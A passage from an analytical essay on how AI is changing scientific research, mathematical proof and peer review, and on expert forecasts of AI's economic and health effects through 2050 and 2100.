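Some of this gap may come from how the team counted AI users. In the career data, a scientist counted as a user after publishing one AI paper, and people who publish a lot have more chances to write one. If AI papers were distributed at random, someone with 30 papers would be nine times as likely to have one as someone with three. The advantages persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI use caused them.

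They measured the range of topics by using another language model to place every paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent smaller range than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers follow up on a popular result without building on each other's work.

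The most likely reason is that AI needs a lot of data. The team found that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with plentiful data, and that a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Questions about how natural phenomena began may get less attention because little data exists on them.

The study's 5 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, which are still more than 99 percent of the total, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. The overall range would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from topics that nobody else then studied. The map is based on the text of the papers, so AI papers may lie closer together partly because they share technical vocabulary. Most of the data predate ChatGPT, although the early figures for newer AI look similar.

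*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel and more cited on average. Greater novelty is compatible with a narrower range of topics, because a hundred papers can each contain something new even if they are all about proteins.

### When AI filters out too much

AI could also narrow what each scientist reads. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, built a growth model in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people use the condensed version to come up with new ideas:

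- refined knowledge = stock of knowledge / quality of AI
- growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Better AI leaves people with less to read. That helps if they were overwhelmed, but AI may also filter out something that would have been useful. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways, which road builders later used to stop cars from skidding. An AI tool that searched only for research on roads might have missed the work on runway grooves.

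Research productivity is therefore highest at some ideal amount of refined knowledge. Call the actual amount x and the ideal x̂. The model's equation then simplifies to

research productivity = highest possible value × exp(−b · [ln(x/x̂)]²)

where b sets how quickly productivity falls on either side of the ideal. If b is 1, for example, someone with half or twice the ideal amount is 62 percent as productive as they could be. The effect of faster progress in AI depends on where researchers start.

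| Refined knowledge at the start | What faster AI progress does to it | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Far too little | Raises it | Rises |
| Slightly too little (the "AI trap") | Lowers it | Falls |
| Too much | Lowers it | Rises |

In the trap, a sudden improvement in AI slows discovery if the number of researchers stays the same. In this model, however, faster AI progress always raises long-run growth. Where it makes each researcher less productive, as in the trap, more people have to go into research to compensate. Suppose AI progress speeds up by a fifth and each researcher becomes a tenth less productive. Long-run growth also rises by a fifth, but the share of the workforce doing research has to rise by a third.

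The long-run result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Refined knowledge has to settle at a constant level, so the stock of knowledge must grow as fast as AI improves. Mi and colleagues also assume that only people can have new ideas, and they don't estimate whether any real economy is in the trap. Recent mathematics suggests that AI can connect distant knowledge rather than filter it out, since several of the best-known AI proofs combined tools from separate fields. The trap is more plausible where companies use specialised tools that search only one industry's research.

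### More papers than people can check

Economists are already dealing with a surge in papers. In July 2026, about a quarter of new working papers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, contained writing done with AI, according to an analysis reported by the Hindustan Times. The Journal of Political Economy plans to charge up to $500 per submission in 2027 to discourage poor AI papers. The fee would make it expensive to submit automated papers in bulk, but people who write one careful paper would also have to pay it.

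AI can now do the analysis as well as the writing. At the University of Zurich, David Yanagizawa-Drott runs a project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation, in which AI agents use public data to estimate the effects of government policies. In one paper, the agents found that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially reduced investment in construction. When he and a colleague had an AI verifier check 1,000 of the papers, it found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. Some of the severe ones invalidated a paper's main result. The project warns people not to base policy on its papers.

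For comparison, The Economist and the company Refine checked 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and found a severe error in about one in ten. The two groups of papers aren't directly comparable, because the human papers had already passed peer review at the most selective journals and the two checks used different methods. But the error rates show roughly how much checking is needed. At the automated papers' rate, someone has to check more than six papers on average to find one without a severe error, compared with 1.1 at the published papers' rate.

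Automated research also makes it easier to find patterns that are due only to chance. At the usual standard of evidence, about 5 percent of analyses will show an effect for a policy that has none. A person who tries 20 analyses can expect one false result, and an AI agent that tries 1,000 can expect 50. Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell calculated that guarding against this would take about 50 extra checks for a paper by a human and about 7,000 for a paper by an AI agent, which is too many to be practical.

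AI can do some of the work of checking scientific papers. In one study, it tried to reproduce the results of 48 social-science papers from their raw data and a description of their methods. Where its results differed from the published ones, the AI and the original authors were at fault about equally often, and with better models a larger share of the errors were the authors'. But in an experiment with economic theory papers, AI was better at testing a suspected flaw than at finding where to look for one.

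Mathematicians have the same problem when a proof isn't written in a form a computer can check. Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that publishing more papers doesn't necessarily lead to more progress. Scientists have published more and more for decades while research productivity has fallen, so a shortage of papers probably isn't holding science back. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth borrows another analysis's comparison to a motorway, where extra lanes don't help if the queue is at a tollbooth.

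AI could increase the number of sound papers scientists write but reduce the number that pass review. Suppose scientists submit 1,000 papers a year, half of them sound, and reviewers can check all 1,000. Reviewers approve the 500 sound papers. Then AI triples submissions to 3,000, but only a quarter are sound. Scientists are now writing 750 sound papers, but reviewers can still check only 1,000 submissions. If they pick those at random, they find about 250 sound papers, half as many as before.

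AI could speed up checking too. In this example, reviewers who could check twice as many papers would again find 500 sound ones, and those who could check all 3,000 would find 750. The long record of more papers and steady or slower growth also doesn't show that extra research is useless, because growth would have slowed much more if research effort had stopped rising.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI that only makes papers easier to write, which adds papers to the queue without adding research. Their argument is weaker for AI that runs experiments, finds errors or proves theorems that a computer can check.

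### Proofs that are certain before anyone can explain them

For most of history, mathematicians could confirm a proof only by following its reasoning, so checking that a statement was true also taught them why. The proof-checking software Lean can confirm a proof even if no one has followed its reasoning. When Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he couldn't fully explain it himself. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called this "frankly completely outrageous", according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote "Now the work on RH can begin" in Alpöge's defense.

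In this case the gap began to close within days, as other mathematicians shortened the proof and explained its basic argument. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem has been more confusing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably correct, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

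#### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after OpenAI announced that solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other people had signed it. They mainly argue that solving a problem is only a tool for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because people had to develop new methods to do it, and then spent years simplifying those methods and teaching them to students. The medallists fear that if AI companies use such problems to test their models, mathematicians will get the answers without the methods. They also complain that companies announce results too quickly to credit earlier work properly.

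OpenAI responded by asking some mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up a group called AGMAI, which says it is independent, has nine unpaid members and has no power over any company's decisions. One member, Martin Hairer, had also signed the letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says members can say whatever they like in public, apart from confidential matters.

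The group's advice influenced OpenAI's release of 372 solved problems in October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes procedures for correcting the papers and adding missing citations. The company also promised better writing in future and offered to pay for conferences on the results. But it published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the problems, the Hindustan Times reports.

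These changes deal with how OpenAI presents its results, but they don't address the medallists' objection to using open problems as a benchmark. The advisory group will not advise the company on how fast to advance its own mathematical research (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*).

Some mathematicians who share the medallists' concerns still disagreed with the letter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, says that many mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He says it would be strange to blame machines for getting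 very good at what they reward.

### Whether progress needs human understanding

People value understanding both for its own sake and because it helps them make further discoveries.

Henry Cohn (2026), a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that usefulness depends on understanding, because people who don't understand a subject often ask the wrong question, and then a correct answer doesn't help them much. His example of a result that nobody can use is Shinichi Mochizuki's long attempt to prove the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have been unable to follow the attempted proof fully, and it has had little influence.

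In that example, mathematicians don't know whether Mochizuki's proof is correct, which is a separate problem from not understanding it. If Lean confirmed it, they could start using the conjecture in other proofs the next day, even if nobody understood why it was true. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, and he sees using checked AI proofs as a continuation of that practice.

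Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. Trials can show that a treatment works even if no one knows why. But once scientists understand the mechanism, they can look for other drugs that use it, which is the kind of further discovery Cohn has in mind.

People can benefit from a result without understanding it. But they have needed to understand results to decide what to investigate next, which is also the task AI has so far done least well. If AI learns to choose good questions, it could build on its own results, as it has begun to do in mathematics, without waiting for people to understand them.

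Understanding would still be valuable for its own sake. Cohn says understanding the world is part of what makes life meaningful, and faster growth wouldn't replace that. AI's discoveries could make a society richer while fewer people knew why they were true. People who care about understanding would still have reason to pay for clear explanations, even ones that never led to another invention.

### Training and careers

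Learning mathematics takes practice, and students get much of it from problems that AI can now solve. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, so he understood the topic much better when he later studied it in class. Students miss this kind of practice if they ask AI for the answer, or if they never try a problem because AI has already solved it.

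Terence Tao, who signed the medallists' letter, says young mathematicians may lose years of work because of the rush of AI results, Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*. A doctoral student may spend several years on one problem, and an AI company can publish the solution before the student finishes. Tao and others want to change mathematical training, for example by giving more weight to how well students defend their work in person.

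The best measurements of careers come from the natural sciences, where Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members.

| Average number per team | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |

These figures are per team, so they don't show whether the total number of jobs fell. If AI made research cheap enough to support 45 percent more teams, the total number of junior scientists would be the same as before. The difference may also have little to do with AI replacing people, since a project that analyses existing data needs fewer people than one that collects new samples. Junior scientists who used AI were somewhat more likely to go on to lead a project, although the evidence for this was statistically weak. AI may therefore help the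 young scientists who get a place on a team while reducing the number of places, but these data can't confirm the reduction.

### Research that only a few companies can do

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with 10,000 AI agents running on a model the public couldn't use, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. An opinion article, Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, puts the computing cost at $15 million to $20 million. Few university departments could spend that on one problem.

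Cost is a smaller obstacle for most problems. Many researchers could have afforded the computing used for an average result in OpenAI's October release, but they didn't have the model. Access to unreleased models may therefore affect who solves the next open problem more than money does.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. This helps people who can't afford a subscription, but OpenAI still decides what they can use and when. In the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement about AI, mathematicians asked governments to pay for public computing as an alternative to the companies' systems, according to The Next Web.

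These examples show that a few companies have an advantage in mathematics, where most of the work is computing, but not what share of all research capacity those companies control. Biologists also need cells, instruments and patients, most of which AI companies don't control.

AI companies' advantage in mathematics may also be brief. A publicly available version of ChatGPT could find OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture once someone told it that the conjecture was false. If companies keep releasing their models within months, other researchers will miss the first chance at famous problems but can use the same tools soon afterwards. If companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders could fall further behind with each new model.

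## Forecasts of income, health and inequality for 2050 and 2100

Growth models can produce almost any future, depending on a few numbers that nobody has measured well. Another approach is to ask knowledgeable people to weigh the arguments and give numerical estimates of AI's effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their team included Phil Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have both worked on models of explosive growth.

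### What economists expect by 2050

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and less often cited than those who didn't. Correcting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

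Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

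An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenarios did not specify how much companies would use AI. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for 2030. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

The table shows the median economist's forecasts for 2050, first with all scenarios taken into account and then assuming rapid progress.

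| | Latest figure | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

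The overall growth forecast of 2.5 percent is about the same as current growth, but official forecasters expect growth to slow to between about 1.3 and 1.6 percent by the late 2040s as the population ages. Economists therefore seem to expect AI to offset the slowdown.

Even the forecasts for rapid progress have historical precedents. US output grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth of households last held 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s. The median economist's 80 percent range for growth in this scenario was 1 to 7 percent. Superforecasters expected 4 percent and the AI experts 5.3 percent. Every group's median was far below 30 percent, a common threshold for explosive growth.

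The economists' main reason was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres.

These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but weaker ones for 2050, when companies would have had 20 years to adopt AI that does years of research in months. Productivity growth of only 2.5 percent would then require very strong bottlenecks or lasting resistance to using AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may also have stayed close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

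### Why economists still disagree when they assume the same AI

Economists disagree about AI's effect on growth even when they all assume the same scenario for AI progress. When they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts for growth in the late 2020s ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. This spread counts against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how good AI will get.

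Karger and colleagues divided the total variance of these growth forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. About 79 percent came from each economist's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 5 percent from each one's uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Another 16 percent came from disagreement among economists about how much growth to expect from the same level of AI, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

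That last figure is so small partly because of who answered. Half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent, and they typically expected it to add about one percentage point to growth. So an economist who puts the chance 10 points higher than a colleague will forecast only about 0.1 points more growth. If the sample had included many people who think rapid progress is nearly certain and would bring growth of 20 percent, disagreement about AI's abilities would have mattered much more.

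Each scenario also covered both thinking and physical work. Respondents who departed from the rapid scenario usually imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. Some apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about robots, as it is between Peter McCluskey and Charles Jones. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small.

### Longer lives, but not happier ones

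Forecasts of health come from a separate project, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, who answer new questions about AI every month. LEAP also includes superforecasters and members of the public. In June and July 2026, LEAP's questions covered AI's possible benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

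US life expectancy is now 79 years. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 95 if it progresses rapidly. Life expectancy here means how long a newborn would live on average if death rates stayed at that year's levels.

American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. The experts expect it to rise by 16 years in the next 77, to 2100, if AI progresses rapidly. They therefore expect very advanced AI to extend lives only slightly faster than medicine and public health did after the Second World War. This is still a large effect, because they expect a gain of only six years if AI progresses slowly, and further gains have to come mostly from keeping old people alive. But it is far below Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could double the human lifespan.

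Many respondents thought richer Americans would gain more years of life than poorer ones. Optimists expected AI to help treat the leading causes of death at prices most people could afford. Others noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so life expectancy in the United States could rise just by catching up.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents doubted that AI-discovered drugs would be the main reason for the decline in the near term, because they blamed today's deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis for decades, which supports this view. Several respondents thought AI could still save many lives by making poor countries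 richer.

The panel expects life satisfaction to hardly change. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever happens with AI. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much. Some thought few people would share in the new wealth, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". Economists in the other survey expected Americans to be slightly less satisfied in 2050 after rapid progress, at 6.5, down from 6.7 today.

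The stable average is good evidence that temporary shocks have little lasting effect, but weaker evidence about decades of unusually fast growth, which the world has not had since these polls began. The global forecasts also stop at 2040, long before anyone could benefit from a life expectancy of 95.

### Who would get the gains

The economists' forecasts suggest that most of the extra income would go to people who own capital. In the rapid scenario, output in 2050 would be about 25 percent higher than in their overall forecast, but workers' share of it would fall from 50 to 45 percent. Workers as a group would then earn about 13 percent more, and owners of capital about 38 percent more. The median household's income would be only 7 percent higher.

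These calculations are rough because they combine answers to separate questions. But the AI experts' answers suggest the same pattern even more strongly. In the rapid scenario, they expected faster growth than the economists did, yet a lower median household income, at $95,000, and a workers' share of only 40 percent.

Economists also expected labor force participation in 2050 to be about four percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, a difference of roughly 10 million people. They forecast unemployment of only 6 percent, since people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

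How much this affects living standards depends on taxes and public spending, which many respondents expected to change if AI progressed rapidly. About 72 percent of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14 percent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public.

Income figures may also leave out some of AI's benefit. LEAP's median expert thought chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. Most of that benefit would not appear in income figures. A minority of heavy users raises the average, so the typical user's benefit is smaller.

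Poor countries may gain less than rich ones. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert on the panel expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, up from about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. Developing economies would grow by about 6 percent, up from 4.4 percent in 2025 but only slightly faster than in the 2000s.

The gap between the two growth rates determines how fast poor countries catch up. At 4.4 and 2 percent, the total output of developing economies doubles relative to that of advanced economies in about 30 years. At 6 and 5 percent, both groups grow faster, but the doubling takes about 73 years.

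Respondents worried that robots and AI would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and take away the jobs that used to move people out of low-productivity work. Ian Goldin of the University of Oxford makes the same argument in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*. Chatbots threaten the jobs of more than 17 million call-centre workers worldwide, while Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with its population growth. The World Bank is more hopeful because developing countries have skipped older technologies before, for example by adopting mobile phones without first building landlines. Goldin replies that mobile phones did not replace the low-wage, repetitive work that helped other countries begin to develop.

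### A much larger economy by 2030, or hardly any gain

Some forecasts are far outside the survey medians. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that US output could rise from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. BOL News reports that the figure came from Anthropic's internal economic models. This would be an increase of 47 percent, although the article describes it as nearly double. Output would have to grow about 10 percent a year to reach $44 trillion in four years. At the economists' 2.5 percent, it would reach that level in about 2042.

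Clark conceded that the number might sound "very outlandish". He expects better AI to produce scientific breakthroughs and new industries, and said that growth this fast would require them. That doesn't explain why they would arrive by 2030. Four years is about as long as the AI-designed drug rentosertib needs for its last trial and approval alone. Anthropic also sells AI, and outsiders can't check its internal models.

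Goldin calls such forecasts an illusion. He expects AI to do little for productivity in childcare, elderly care, construction and hospitality. It could help much more in manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20 percent of the US and British economies. He calculates that even if AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20 percent.

Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the present US rate. It would be small only if it took several decades. Goldin also assumes that robots will remain of little use in care and construction, which is reasonable for the next few years but much harder to defend for 2100.

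He thinks other effects of AI will slow growth. Data centres could raise energy prices and interest rates, and a crash in AI shares could cause a recession. Better treatment of diseases such as diabetes could let people live longer before medicine has learned to treat dementia, and more workers would then have to care for old people. A crash would probably matter little by the end of the century, but the cost of care could last for decades. That cost would depend on whether people are healthy in the extra years of life that LEAP forecasts.

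Karger and colleagues cite an even lower estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, in which generative AI raises output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. They also cite a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace most human labour.

### A test in mathematics

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert put the chance at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

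OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution on 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey. Understanding AI reports that a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, after superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Many of the doubters had argued that these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond the reach of current AI, and noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One panellist cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. By December 2026, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reported that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, expected scientific breakthroughs that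 once seemed decades away to come much sooner.

The forecast error is smaller than it looks because the question had strict rules. A problem counted as solved only once the institute recognised the solution, at least two years after publication. The only earlier prize took more than seven years. So even if AI solved two problems in 2026, the official answer for 2030 could still be no. Some forecasters may have expected AI to find a proof by 2030 but doubted that the institute would accept it in time.

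In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He based the higher numbers mainly on an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

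The rules are no excuse for the forecasts of when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. The table includes median dates from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

| When | Who | Expected proof |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Around 2050 |
| A week before the proof | Metaculus | 2035 |

The first of these medians came from only 21 people, and Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update old forecasts. Reports of Tao's view differ. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, in Hindustan Times, says he thought people and AI might prove it by 2050. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, says he did not expect a proof before then and thought it would take a new kind of AI and new mathematics. In both accounts his estimate was off by more than 20 years, because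 the proof came the next month.

Yet Tao had correctly predicted the broader trend, which was easier to forecast than when a particular problem would be solved. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, published in December 2025, he expected AI to solve thousands of conjectures within a few years, including some famous ones.

### What the miss means for growth to 2100

An event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so a single result can't show that the panel's forecasts were badly calibrated, but it can help us decide which forecasters to trust. The most confident quarter of experts had given AI at least a 50 percent chance of success by 2030, while the least confident quarter had given it 10 percent or less. Setting aside the delay in official recognition, the most confident group had rated the result at least five times as likely as the least confident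 group had, so the optimists about AI in mathematics deserve more trust than before.

The Riemann proof adds less evidence that forecasters underestimate AI than an unrelated forecasting error would, because the same advances in AI made both proofs possible. But forecasters have underestimated AI outside mathematics too. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

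Such surprises are a good reason to raise the 14 percent chance that the economists give to rapid progress, but by their own estimates this would change their growth forecasts only a little. If they became certain of rapid progress, their growth forecast for 2050 would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. To expect growth of 10 percent, they would also have to change their minds about how fast companies adopt AI and how much the remaining human tasks limit output, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence about either.

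The same distinction applies to Clark's forecast. Mayland did well by taking an AI company's leader seriously about mathematics, where the company could see its models improving before anyone else could. Anthropic has no similar early evidence of how quickly hospitals and construction firms will change.

The miss does weaken the argument, made in both debates, that something won't happen because it never has. Some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it, much as forecasters doubted AI because mathematicians had solved so few Millennium problems. The economic record deserves more weight because it is much longer and includes several major technologies, but none of them could do most human work.

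People can also easily overreact to a breakthrough. One prediction market asked whether someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the odds rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought the original odds were too low and the new ones too high.

Forecasters have also proven their skill only over periods much shorter than the time left until 2050, which is more than 8,000 days away. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict them 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

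Forecasts for 2050 may also miss AI's largest effects. In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The median forecast for its arrival, if it comes this century, was 2050, so much of its effect on incomes would come in the second half of the century. Neither survey covered growth in that period. If growth stayed within the economists' range for rapid progress, 1 to 7 percent a year, output would rise between 1.6-fold and 29-fold from 2050 to 2100.

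Evidence about adoption will narrow that range more than another proof would. Workers used generative AI for about 3 percent of US work hours in 2024. The median economist expects that share to reach 10 percent in 2030, or 24 percent if AI progresses rapidly. If the share passes 24 percent well before then, companies are adopting AI faster than economists think they can, and economists' growth forecasts are probably too low. If the share stays near 10 percent even though AI can do most of the work, their cautious forecasts for 2050 will seem much more justified.
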